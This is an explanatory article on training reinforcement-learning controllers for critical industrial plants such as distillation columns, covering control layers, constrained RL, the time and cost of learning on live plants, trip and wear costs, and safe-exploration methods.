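# Training AI controllers for critical industrial plants: the risks of learning on live systems, and how simulation and staged deployment reduce them

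## Industrial plants, their control systems and controllers that learn

Industrial process control keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels where its engineers want them. Refineries, power stations, water works and chemical plants all depend on it, and engineers have traditionally written the control rules by hand. A learning controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Plant owners are interested because it may find cheaper ways to run equipment that nobody has managed to model well. But trial and error on a live plant, meaning one in normal production rather than a simulator or test rig, can spoil product, stop production, damage equipment or injure people. Much of the engineering effort therefore goes into doing as little trial and error as possible on live plants.

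Some plants are critical infrastructure, meaning that the public depends on what they supply. A shutdown at a plasticiser factory costs its owner money and delays its customers, whereas a shutdown at a water works may leave a town without drinking water. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, covers the control equipment behind essential public services. Its examples of dangerous systems include dams and wastewater treatment. The factory and the water works use similar sensors, valves and control computers, so much of what engineers learn in one applies in the other, but shutdowns differ because a chemical plant can usually shut down safely when something goes wrong, while shutting down a water works or a power station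 does harm by interrupting the supply.

### From the valve to the control room

The running example is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Feed flows in partway up, steam heats the liquid at the bottom, the lighter components rise as vapour, and the heavier ones collect in a pool at the base and drain through a valve. If the pool's level falls too low, the pump below draws in vapour, which can wreck it, and if the level rises too high, liquid backs up into the column and the separation fails. In this example, the level gauge reads from 0 to 100%, the engineers want it near 50%, and an alarm sounds if it goes below 30% or above 70%.

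The lowest layer is the hardware that touches the process, such as a sensor that measures the level and a valve that changes the outflow. CISA sorts plant equipment by the Purdue Model, a widely used scheme of numbered levels, and puts sensors and valves at level 0. Level 1 holds local controllers, the small computers that each regulate one piece of the process. Level 2 covers supervision of a whole unit, often through a distributed control system (DCS), which links the unit's control loops and gives operators their screens. Level 3 includes site-wide supervision and the historian, a database of past readings. Business networks are on the levels above.

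PID loops do most of the moment-to-moment work. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative, after the three terms in the rule:

valve opening = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap between the measured level and its setpoint, or target value, and the three K's are constants an engineer tunes. If the level reads 55% against a setpoint of 50%, the first term opens the drain valve in proportion to the gap. The second keeps opening it while any gap remains, which removes a small error that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the level is changing. PID controllers dominate this layer, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, but they depend on good tuning, which is hard when the process is complex or changes over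 time.

A PID loop also uses one measurement to adjust one valve, but the variables in a column affect one another. More steam boils off more liquid, which lowers the level and changes the purity of the product. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these interactions with an explicit model of the process. At each step, a computer predicts how the column will respond to various sequences of moves over, say, the next hour, and finds the cheapest sequence that keeps every variable within its limits. It applies only the first move, then takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. In many plants, those moves are new setpoints for the PID loops underneath. Bloor and colleagues call MPC the most established of the advanced methods and count its direct handling of constraints (limits on an action or a measured quantity) as a major advantage. MPC works less well when the process is highly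 nonlinear, when uncertainty is hard to express mathematically, or when the optimisation takes too long to solve.

Operators supervise these control systems. They watch the screens, answer alarms and change setpoints. When a loop works badly, they switch it to manual and move the valve themselves. If the column's level passes 70%, an operator might cut the feed while working out why.

The safety instrumented system has sensors, logic and valves separate from those of the other layers, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. On the column, a second level sensor might close the feed and steam valves at 90%, whatever the DCS is commanding. Engineers call such an automatic emergency shutdown a trip. Because the system is separate, a bad command from a learning controller should leave the protection intact. The controller still should not experiment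 up to the limit, because a trip interrupts production and strains equipment, and the system guards only against the dangers its designers foresaw.

### Why learning controllers usually adjust setpoints

A learning controller could in principle go anywhere in this stack. On a live plant it usually goes near the top, where it chooses setpoints and the PID loops still move the valves. On the column, it might choose a new level setpoint (between 40 and 60%) and a new steam-flow setpoint every ten minutes.

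Bloor and colleagues favour this arrangement for processes that engineers already understand well. Proven regulatory controllers keep the plant stable, while the learned part optimises for economic goals as prices and demand change. Engineers can also clamp a setpoint to a range they trust, and ten minutes gives an operator time to object. If someone switches the learning controller off, the PID loops hold the last target or take new ones from the fallback controller, a trusted conventional controller kept ready to take over.

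The clamp offers limited protection because a setpoint within the allowed range can still be a poor choice for the current feed rate or steam flow. For example, the clamp allows any level setpoint between 40 and 60%, but moving from 50 to 60% halves the distance to the high alarm. A surge of feed that the column would have absorbed at 50% might then set off the alarm.

Some learned controllers work below the top layer. Google's controllers for data-centre cooling chose targets for existing equipment, but Yokogawa's controller at a Japanese chemical plant operated two valves of a distillation column directly. Bloor and colleagues see a case for learning control from process data where physical models are poor, and they describe hybrids in which the learned part tunes a PID controller instead of replacing it.

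### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The state is the plant's condition at a given moment, which for the column means its level, temperatures, compositions and flows. An action is a choice of values for the settings the controller may change, here the two setpoints. After each action the plant moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because the feed varies. The controller then receives a reward, a number that engineers define so that higher is better, such as the value of the product from the last ten minutes minus the cost of the steam. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions. Observations often contain less information than the full state, because sensors are noisy and some quantities have no sensor, so a policy may need recent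 history as well as the latest readings.

The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that varies by chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the total reward that follows from taking action u in state x. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with what happened, namely the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state x′, and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way:

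Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α[r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)]

The maximum is over the actions u′ available in the new state. The rule uses no model of the column, which is much of its appeal, but its estimate for an untried action remains a guess.

The controller therefore has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. In a simple scheme, it usually picks the action with the best estimated result and otherwise picks one at random. With one decision every ten minutes and a random choice 1% of the time, the column would get about ten random setpoints a week.

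A program learning chess can lose a million times without harm, because each loss ends with a fresh board, and thousands of copies can play at once, faster than any human game. The column is a single piece of equipment that runs in real time, and nobody can reset it. A bad steam setpoint may not affect the product for an hour, and by then the controller has taken several more actions, so it is unclear which one caused the problem. Operators may then spend the rest of the shift getting the product back to specification. If liquid has flooded the column or a pump has failed, the next attempt starts from a damaged plant.

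Plants tolerate some experimenting. Engineers who build an MPC model routinely move a setpoint by a few per cent and record the response, but a person chooses the size and timing of each move and usually warns the control room first. Exploration becomes dangerous when nobody has limited it in advance, and the basic RL objective contains only reward, with no such limit.

### Adding limits to the problem

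The standard remedy is to give the controller a second quantity to keep track of. Alongside the reward, engineers define a cost c that counts something unwanted, such as each minute the column's level spends outside its band. Its expected total under a policy is J_C(π), and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the most cost the engineers will accept. The name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. Bloor and colleagues write the same problem as minimising one expected cost while keeping others below their limits, which is how process engineers tend to think; a change of sign turns one version into the other.

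A constraint on expected violations can still allow a rare, severe one. Suppose the limit is an average of one minute a day outside the band. One policy lets the level stray to 71% for a minute every day. Another keeps the level within the band for 99 days, then leaves it outside for 100 minutes on the hundredth, long enough to flood the column. Both average one minute a day, so both satisfy the constraint. For this reason, Bloor and colleagues judge constraints in expectation insufficient for most engineering systems. They distinguish statistical safety, which holds on average, from hard safety, which holds at every time step. A chance constraint lies between the two. It requires the plant to be within its limits at each step with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

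If the cost can never be negative, setting d to zero requires an expected total cost of zero, which rules out all violations except those with zero probability. This is a sound specification for a finished policy, but a controller that learns by trial and error discovers which actions incur the cost by taking them.

A common solution method shows the problem plainly. It turns the constraint into a price λ and maximises

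J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

while raising λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Run this on a live column with a low starting price, and the price goes up only after the level has been out of bounds too often. In a simulator that sequence does no harm.

Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during training from safety in deployment, once the policy has settled. They write that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while the standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety in deployment. The remaining safety has to come from other measures, such as training away from the plant or using a safety filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions before they reach it.

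### What "trained on the plant" can mean

People use this phrase for activities with quite different risks.

Live training, in the strict sense, means changing a controller's behaviour using the results of its own actions on a live plant. For example, the column's controller tries a higher steam setpoint, and its policy changes depending on whether the product improves or worsens. Any harm from this exploration occurs on the real plant, and the policy running today may differ from the one engineers tested last week.

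Engineers can instead train the policy beforehand, freeze it, and connect it to the column, where it controls the live plant without learning. This removes exploration risk if they also switch off any random choices. The policy can still be wrong, either because the simulator was wrong or because the plant has changed since training and a frozen policy cannot correct for the change. CISA lists such drift among the main risks of AI in control systems, noting that a model loses accuracy on data unlike its training data and that changes to the production process can affect its performance.

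To retrain a controller from plant data, engineers export a few months of readings from the historian, train a new version of the policy away from the plant, test it, and install it in place of the old one. If the readings come from periods when operators or a conventional controller ran the plant, no one took exploratory actions to train the learning controller. If they come from periods when the learning controller was in charge, the process meets the definition of live training, although it is slower and people can inspect each new version before it acts. The protection this gives depends on how thoroughly they inspect. A pipeline that retrains and reinstalls the policy every night without review is close to continuous live training.

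Real projects mix offline and online training. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Gil and colleagues on open-air tanks that grow algae, where a controller first learned to imitate a PID controller from its recorded behaviour and was then fine-tuned daily on the real tanks. They also cite an industrial distillation column whose temperature controller learned from historical records before being fine-tuned online. The label "trained offline" would describe only the first stage of either controller's training.

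### Industrial use in 2026

The following accounts and figures come mostly from companies that own or sell the systems. The most useful distinction is between systems that advise a person, who then decides what to do, and systems that send commands to the plant without a person approving each one.

COMPAS advises plant operators, who see a recommended way of running the plant on a dashboard and make the final decision. Evonik, the German chemicals group, said on 16 November 2026 that COMPAS was already in use at the Marl and Antwerp sites of its Oxeno business. One application is the production of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from a mixture of very similar molecules. The team simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model that it had checked against plant data, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Evonik reports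 about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications. COMPAS is a learned model of the process, and Evonik describes no trial and error on the plant.

Honeywell, a large American supplier of control systems, has products that advise operators and products that also make automated decisions. In November 2025 it announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where the software helps operators make quicker and better-informed decisions (Honeywell, 2025). On 9 June 2026 it introduced Experion Cognition, which includes Operations Assistant and is described as "making recommendations and automated decisions" (Honeywell, 2026). The company says that in several pilots the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents, and it planned a commercial release for the third quarter of 2026.

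The demonstration site for Experion Cognition was the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 its owner, Borouge, reported completing a proof of concept in a live production environment. Borouge said the results indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are projections from a trial, not savings already made. Experion Cognition appears to both advise operators and act on its own, but neither company specified which decisions it carried out without an operator's approval, or whether any part of it learned from the results of its own actions.

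The clearest case of AI acting directly on a plant is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* gives the companies' October 2025 account, which says that several RL agents directly control acid gas removal there after training in a simulator and a three-phase introduction. In Control Global's 2026 trade-press article *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa speaker says that users can get recommendations from generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, but do not yet use it for closed-loop control, in which outputs act on the plant without a person approving each one.

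RL control may soon be easier to buy. Yokogawa made it a standard function of its CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). This source is an automated French news summary, so it is weaker than a company release. The function runs inside the field controller, which also runs the ordinary control loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens much as they would a PID loop.

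## Estimating the time and money that learning on a live plant would take

RL software that runs inside a standard field controller is easier to install, but on a live plant it learns no faster than the plant runs. An engineer can therefore estimate how long live training would take, and roughly what it would cost, before connecting the software to the plant.

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes collects 288 samples a day, so a million samples take about 9.5 years. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a factory's heating network that decides every three minutes. At that rate, a million samples take about 5.7 years. The distillation column's controller, which decides every ten minutes, would need about 19 years.

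Shortening the interval between decisions collects samples faster, but each sample adds less new information. If the column's product takes an hour to respond to a change in steam, twelve samples from that hour mostly record the same event. Lademann and colleagues add that frequent decisions lengthen the planning horizon, which can make the control problem harder. Some of the patterns their controller needs to learn, such as electricity prices and factory demand, also follow daily and weekly cycles, so four months of three-minute decisions would give almost 58,000 samples but cover only about 17 weekends.

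### How many steps common algorithms need

The two most established algorithms for controlling continuous settings, such as temperatures and flows, are soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just collected and then discards it, so it usually needs more steps than SAC.

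Recent simulation studies give a rough basis for these estimates. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained SAC and two related algorithms on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with three settings to adjust. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) used a simulated stirred-tank reactor among other test problems. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) used simulated walking and running robots, which show how the algorithms differ but are a poor guide to plants.

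| Task | Algorithm | Steps | Time at five minutes a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Benchmark | SAC and relatives | 35,000 | 4 months |
| Stirred-tank reactor | SAC | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| Stirred-tank reactor | PPO | 3,000,000 | 28.5 years |
| Robots | SAC | 115,000 to 905,000 | 1.1 to 8.6 years |
| Robots | PPO | 950,000 to 1,640,000 | 9 to 15.6 years |

The robot figures are the numbers of steps each algorithm took to reach a set score. The figures for the two industrial tasks are the amounts of training the researchers chose, so fewer steps might have been enough. The reactor's own interval was one minute, which would cut the time for SAC's 300,000 steps to about seven months.

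The four months estimated for the Industrial Benchmark include 10,000 random steps at the start. On a plant with five-minute decisions, that would mean five weeks of random settings before the controller began to use what it had learned. The researchers also trained each algorithm 50 times, for a total of 1.75 million steps per algorithm. Engineers rely on repeated runs to choose an algorithm's internal settings. These runs cost little in a simulator, but on a live plant engineers would be lucky to get two.

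Step counts also don't carry over reliably from one process to another. SAC used fewer steps than PPO in both comparisons above, which would favor it for a slow plant. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compared the two on an industrial compressed-air system, where PPO converged much faster and SAC failed to converge reliably even after tuning. An engineer who had chosen SAC for that system based on the published counts might have spent a year of production learning that it didn't converge reliably.

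Model-based RL needs fewer real samples because it learns a model of the process and does much of its training on that model. Bloor and colleagues also describe a version of Q-learning that replaces the usual neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that works well with small data sets. It learned from fewer samples than a standard deep-learning version. The size of the saving depends on the process. Thirty days of five-minute decisions gives 8,640 samples, so a method would have to cut the number of steps by a factor of about 116 to fit a million-step job into that month, or about 35 to fit SAC's 300,000 steps on the reactor. Engineers can check in a simulator whether a given method comes close. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling controller that learned on real buildings with about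 ten thousand samples a month.

### Putting a price on exploration

A first estimate of the money has two parts:

cost = (exploratory steps × average loss per step) + (expected number of trips × cost of a trip)

The figures in this example are invented. A plant earns a margin (revenue minus the cost of feed and energy) of $20,000 an hour, or $1,667 per five-minute step. Its controller trains for a million steps, which take 9.5 years, and 5% of them, or 50,000, are exploratory. If each exploratory step loses 2% of the margin, or about $33, the total loss is about $1.7 million. Suppose exploration also trips the plant once per 50,000 exploratory steps, and a trip costs $1 million. The estimated total is then $2.7 million over the 9.5 years, for a plant that earns a margin of about $175 million a year.

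If the trip rate is ten times higher and nothing else changes, trips cost $10 million and the total rises to $11.7 million.

The trip rate is also the number an engineer is least likely to know. The plant's records show how often it trips under conventional control, but they are little help in predicting how often it would trip while a controller experiments. If every exploratory step carries the same independent risk p of a trip, the chance of seeing no trip in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 50,000, engineers would need about 150,000 exploratory steps without a trip, three times as many as the whole training programme contains. Even if the rate is exactly one in 50,000, there is a 26% chance of two or more trips during training.

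The $33 loss per step may also be too low, because it leaves out any harm that lasts beyond the five-minute step. Suppose instead that each exploratory move costs 2% of the margin for two hours. If one step in twenty is exploratory, the plant would be under the effect of at least one recent move about 71% of the time, and the lost margin would come to about $24 million. Engineers can get a decent estimate of the loss per step in advance by making a few small moves and timing the recovery.

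Delay would also cost the plant money. If the finished controller would raise the margin by 1%, it would be worth $1.75 million a year. Over 9.5 years, the plant could lose up to $17 million by training live instead of using a simulator-trained controller that delivered the same gain immediately. The actual loss would be smaller because the gain would build up gradually during live training, but it could easily exceed the original $2.7 million.

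### What a trip costs

The cost of a trip is the hours of lost production multiplied by their hourly value, plus the cost of repairs and the restart. Most published hourly figures come from companies that sell ways of avoiding downtime.

ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* reports a survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers, most of whom put the cost of unplanned downtime between $10,000 and $500,000 an hour. ABB sells motors and drives, and upgrades for both. An earlier survey that ABB published in 2023 put the typical cost at $125,000 an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour outage would cost $1 million, the same as the invented trip.

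Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), which promotes the company's predictive-maintenance software, draws on 181 interviews and puts the cost of downtime between $36,000 an hour in consumer goods and $2.3 million an hour in a large car plant. For oil and gas, MarketScale's *What's the True Cost of Machine Downtime?* reports $220,000 an hour from an earlier survey by Senseye, whose name is now used for Siemens' software. Siemens found that the oil and gas figure follows the oil price. It reached a record in 2022 and fell back to roughly its 2019 level in 2023, so an old figure could be badly wrong for a refinery today.

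These surveys also count different things from the worked example. Siemens includes lost revenue, along with wages, emergency parts and contract penalties. A stopped plant uses no feed, so lost revenue overstates the loss, possibly by a lot where feed is most of the cost.

Thomas and Weiss (2020) work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and have nothing to sell. In *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, they estimated that maintenance-related downtime cost a large part of US manufacturing $18.1 billion in 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from $9.4 billion to $29.5 billion. That figure covers idle labour, energy and capital. They put lost sales from delays and defects at another $100.2 billion, so whether an estimate includes lost sales can matter more than anything else about it. Their survey had only about 70 responses, none from oil refining or chemicals,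 and they left those industries out, so the most disinterested source doesn't cover many of the plants where people propose using RL.

McKinsey's *The case for doubling down on refinery reliability now* estimates that poor reliability costs a mid-size refinery $20 million to $50 million a year in lost profit. McKinsey advises refiners on this problem, so it may have an interest in a high estimate. The estimate is also an annual total, so it doesn't give the cost of a single trip.

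The plant's own accounts are a better starting point than any of these. At a margin of $20,000 an hour, a trip that costs $1 million is equivalent to 50 hours of lost production, or a one-day shutdown plus $520,000 for repairs, restart and spoiled product. Staff at the plant will know whether that is plausible.

### Spoiled product, wear and staff time

Product that misses its specification has to be run through the column again, sold at a discount or thrown away. Suppose the invented plant makes 20 tonnes an hour and off-specification product sells for $150 a tonne less. Each hour of off-specification product costs $3,000. If one exploratory step in a hundred spoils two hours of product, the 50,000 steps cost another $3 million. Adding this figure would count the loss twice if the average loss per step already includes it.

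The cost of wear is harder to estimate because damage from frequent switching may not show for years. The heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe has two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity, and the manufacturer specifies that they should run for an average of at least three hours at a time. A controller that made a decision every three minutes and explored 5% of the time would make an average of one exploratory decision an hour. If those decisions could switch the units freely, the average run might soon fall below three hours. The controller's designers therefore blocked any action that would stop a unit within three hours of its start. In simulation, the trained controller still ran the units for an average of only 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 under the conventional rules, but the averages were almost equal in a three-day trial on the real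 network.

The best data on wear come from power stations, because many now start, stop and change load more often than their designers intended. Kumar (2020), in *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*, assessed such plants for the body that coordinates the western North American grid. If an older station built for steady running went from 3–6 starts a year to 50, its components might take two to six years to fail, so a review after three months of live training would find nothing wrong. Kumar also found that changing load 25% faster than usual added no measurable cost, but doubling the speed raised costs at steam plants. Limiting how fast a controller may change the load could therefore prevent much of the wear.

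Restarting a power station after a trip also costs money. *U.S. coal plants pinched between economic pressures and inefficient cycling*, a trade article from EUCI, puts the cost at $89,000 to $145,500 for a 500-megawatt coal plant that has been off for less than a day. Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012) found in *Power Plant Cycling Costs* that the maintenance and capital cost of a cold start is typically 1.5 to 3 times that of a hot start. They describe their figures as lower bounds, and costs vary very widely between individual units.

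Staff time is easy to leave out of the estimate. If the plant wants an extra engineer in the control room whenever the controller is exploring, it needs about five people to cover the post day and night. If each costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the post costs $750,000 a year, or about $7 million over 9.5 years. This is more than four times the $1.7 million of lost margin in the first estimate. The same post would cost only about $250,000 for a four-month programme, so learning in fewer steps would also reduce staff costs.

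### The experiments plants already accept

Engineers already experiment on live plants to build the models used in model predictive control (MPC). A webcast from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers reports tens of thousands of MPC installations worldwide and says most of their models come from plant tests.

In a traditional step test, an engineer moves one input, such as the steam flow, and holds it while the process settles. The engineer records how every variable of interest responds, then repeats the test with the next input. Testing a large refinery unit takes 15 to 20 days of round-the-clock work. Some tests instead use a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches an input between two levels at irregular times. Qin and Badgwell surveyed commercial MPC products and found that most used either this kind of signal or a series of steps.

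Practitioners in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* say they agree on the permissible steps with operators and process engineers before a test. They want the largest step that won't drive the process somewhere undesirable, because a large response stands out from the noise. Operators tend to suggest conservative steps at first, and the engineers then look at past trends to see how far the input normally moves. Newer tests leave a preliminary controller running to keep the process within an acceptable range.

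At one sample every five minutes, a 20-day test yields 5,760 samples, about a sixth of the number used for training on the Industrial Benchmark and less than 1% of a million. If the invented plant loses 2% of its margin throughout the test, the test costs $192,000. MPC can work with so little data because the engineer specifies much of the model in advance, usually by assuming that the process is close to linear around its normal operating point. The test is needed only to estimate the gains and delays, and an optimiser then calculates the actions. An RL algorithm without a model has to learn the value of its actions from experience. It may do better where the linear assumption fails, but collecting the extra data it needs costs the plant more money.

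Researchers have worked on shortening even these 20 days. Zhu, in *System identification for process control*, calls building the model the most time-consuming and difficult task in an MPC project. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) attributes most of the modelling cost to the experiments on the plant, and says careful design can make them drastically shorter than ordinary step tests.

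"Plant-friendly" tests limit the size of the moves, the disturbance to the product and the length of the test. Least-costly identification turns this into an optimisation problem:

minimise the cost of the experiment, subject to the resulting model being good enough for the controller

A controller doesn't need a model of every detail of the process. In *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control*, Ebadat, Annergren and colleagues (2013) measured how much an error in the model would degrade control, and designed the test used to build the model to reduce only the errors that matter to control. They found a quicker way to calculate which models are good enough, and tried it numerically on a distillation problem.

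The best experiment depends on the properties it is meant to find. One solution is to start with a rough model and redesign the test as data comes in. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) shows how short such a test can be in an ideal case. For a linear system whose inputs can steer every state variable, the method needs n + m steps, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of inputs. With ten state variables and two setpoints as inputs, that is 12 steps. Noise, unmeasured variables and nonlinearity make real tests far longer, but RL still needs many more steps.

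A step test can also supply data for deciding whether RL is worth trying at all. Schulte and colleagues propose a screening test that needs only measurements and a model. It starts by simulating two predictive controllers, a normal one that assumes no disturbances and an "oracle" that knows every disturbance in advance. The score is the average of

1 − (oracle's cost ÷ normal controller's cost)

If the normal controller's cost is 100 and the oracle's is 97, the score is 0.03. Even perfect knowledge would save only 3%, so a learning controller could improve very little on the normal one.

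If the score is high, the next step is to look at the model's errors. Errors unrelated to the plant's state or the controller's actions are probably noise, which training cannot remove. But if the model underestimates the column's purity whenever the feed rate is high, there is a pattern to learn. On their benchmarks, Schulte and colleagues reliably identified problems where RL brought no measurable improvement over MPC, using up to 21 times less computing time than training an RL controller. On a live plant, a few weeks of step tests and some simulation could avoid years of exploration.

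## Finding out how trial and error could injure people or damage equipment

How often exploration would trip a plant depends on what exploratory actions can physically do to its equipment. Engineers can work out much of this on paper before the controller takes its first action.

### How an exploratory action leads to an accident

Many harmful actions look harmless at first. The trays inside the distillation column hold liquid, and rising vapour keeps most of it from falling through. If the controller cuts steam sharply, the vapour flow weakens and the liquid drains into the pool at the base over the next several minutes. The steam bill drops immediately while the level gauge barely moves, so the cut initially looks beneficial. Once the liquid is falling, no setpoint change will put it back, and if the pool was already high, a trip may be certain before any alarm sounds.

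Moving one piece of equipment can also damage another. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on an explosion at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. In June 2025, valves opened inadvertently and flammable gas flowed backwards into the firebox of a furnace, where it exploded. Fifteen employees evacuated, and Shell estimated the property damage at $95 million. The account doesn't mention AI, but a controller experimenting with the column's steam could likewise disturb other units on the same boiler, and its reward would not reflect those disturbances.

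A faulty sensor hides the danger from the controller. If the level gauge sticks at 50%, every action appears to leave the level unchanged. A conventional controller recovers when someone repairs the gauge, but a learning controller has already changed its policy to fit the false readings.

Some operating limits aren't in any manual and have to be measured. Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained an RL controller on a single-cylinder research engine in a combustion mode where one bad input could severely damage it. The limits weren't known beforehand, so they used a measuring program to find them. The program started from stable settings, moved outwards in small steps, and recorded where the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. The resulting data set covers 68,000 combustion cycles, or about an hour and a half at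 1,500 revolutions a minute.

Early in training, 88.5% of the actions the controller chose in one operating range fell outside those limits, and monitoring software replaced them before they reached the engine. After 27,000 cycles, the share was 12.9%. The engine runs 27,000 cycles in 36 minutes, but the column makes one decision every ten minutes and would need about six months to make as many. The measuring program also had to cross the limits slightly to find them, which is acceptable on a test bench but much less so in a refinery.

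Finally, the reward may not account for damage to equipment. The column's reward counts only product and steam, not metal fatigue in the heat exchanger that boils the liquid, so the controller will learn to swing the steam up and down if that earns slightly more reward. Bedei and colleagues gave safety the largest weights in their reward and efficiency the smallest, and tuned those weights by hand on the test bench.

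### Sorting states by whether harm is still avoidable

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a scheme for sorting a plant's states by whether the controller can still avoid damage. Most of them worked at Siemens, and they had gas turbines in mind. They call a step from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward is below a chosen threshold, τ. They then define three classes of state:

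- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal step from there.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one available action could cause a fatal step or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

An action is classified by the worst outcome it could lead to, so an action that might take the plant from a safe state to a critical one is a critical action.

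Suppose the column trips when its level reaches 90%, and a trip counts as fatal. Suppose also that a deep steam cut brings down enough liquid to raise the level by 25 points, too fast for restored steam to stop it, and that the drain valve can remove 5 of those points in time, leaving a net rise of 20. If the level is 50%, a deep cut takes it to 70%, which is high but not fatal, so the state is safe. If the level is 75%, the state is critical because a deep cut would take it to 95%, although holding the steam steady and opening the drain would bring it down.

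One minute after such a cut, the gauge still reads about 75%, but the state is now supercritical. A controller that observes only the level, without the recent steam flow, cannot tell these two states apart.

Hans and colleagues add two components to keep exploration out of supercritical states. The first is a backup policy, which takes over when the controller reaches an unfamiliar state and leads the plant back to a known, safe area. The plant's fallback controller can serve as the backup policy if it acts safely. On the column, it would hold the steam steady and return the level to 50%. The second is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the controller took a given action and then handed over to the backup policy. If the estimate is below τ, the controller does not take that action.

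If no suitable controller exists, engineers can learn a backup policy from recorded data with a modified form of Q-learning:

Q_min(x, u) = min over x′ of { min[r, max Q_min(x′, u′)] }

Here, the value of action u in state x is the lowest single reward still to come, assuming the worst luck and the best later choices. Ordinary Q-learning adds rewards together, so enough profit can make up for a trip, which is impossible under this rule.

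The researchers tested the scheme on a simulated turbine with two variables, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At each step, the controller can change the fuel by 0.05 or leave it alone, and the humming is then multiplied by roughly twice the fuel level. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1, the reward is 3.58, close to the maximum of 3.61, but the state is supercritical. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and, at the fifth step, 10.3, which pushes the reward below the fatal threshold of −1.

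Exploration stayed safe in both experiments, and the best policies trained on the resulting data matched the optimum. One experiment used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded steps. That policy was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function ruled out some actions unnecessarily and the controller explored less of the turbine's range.

A real plant is far more complex than a turbine with two variables and three actions. Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, and the safety function has to make good estimates for combinations that were not in its training data. The definitions are also very strict, because even the smallest chance of a fatal step counts. On a real column a pump can always fail, so engineers would have to settle for limiting the probability of a fatal step (a chance constraint). And because Hans and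 colleagues define "fatal" by the reward, a hazard that the reward omits cannot count as fatal.

### Why a penalty for accidents comes too late

Giving accidents an enormous penalty doesn't prevent the first one, because a controller learning by trial and error discovers the penalty only by having an accident. Suppose a trip carries a penalty of 1,000,000 points, the controller's initial estimate for a deep steam cut is zero, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. The first trip lowers the estimate to about −100,000, but until then it stays at zero, however large the penalty is.

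Penalising near misses works better. If the controller loses a few points for every minute above 70%, it can learn to keep the level down before anything trips. Bedei and colleagues similarly made the penalty grow with the distance beyond the measured limits. This works when danger builds up gradually and shows in the readings, so it is less useful for the column at 75% with liquid already falling from the trays.

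Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask how a system could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which they take from earlier work, one of two untried actions has an unlimited reward and the other an unlimited loss. With no other information, the system can only guess, so any guarantee of safe learning must rest on some prior knowledge.

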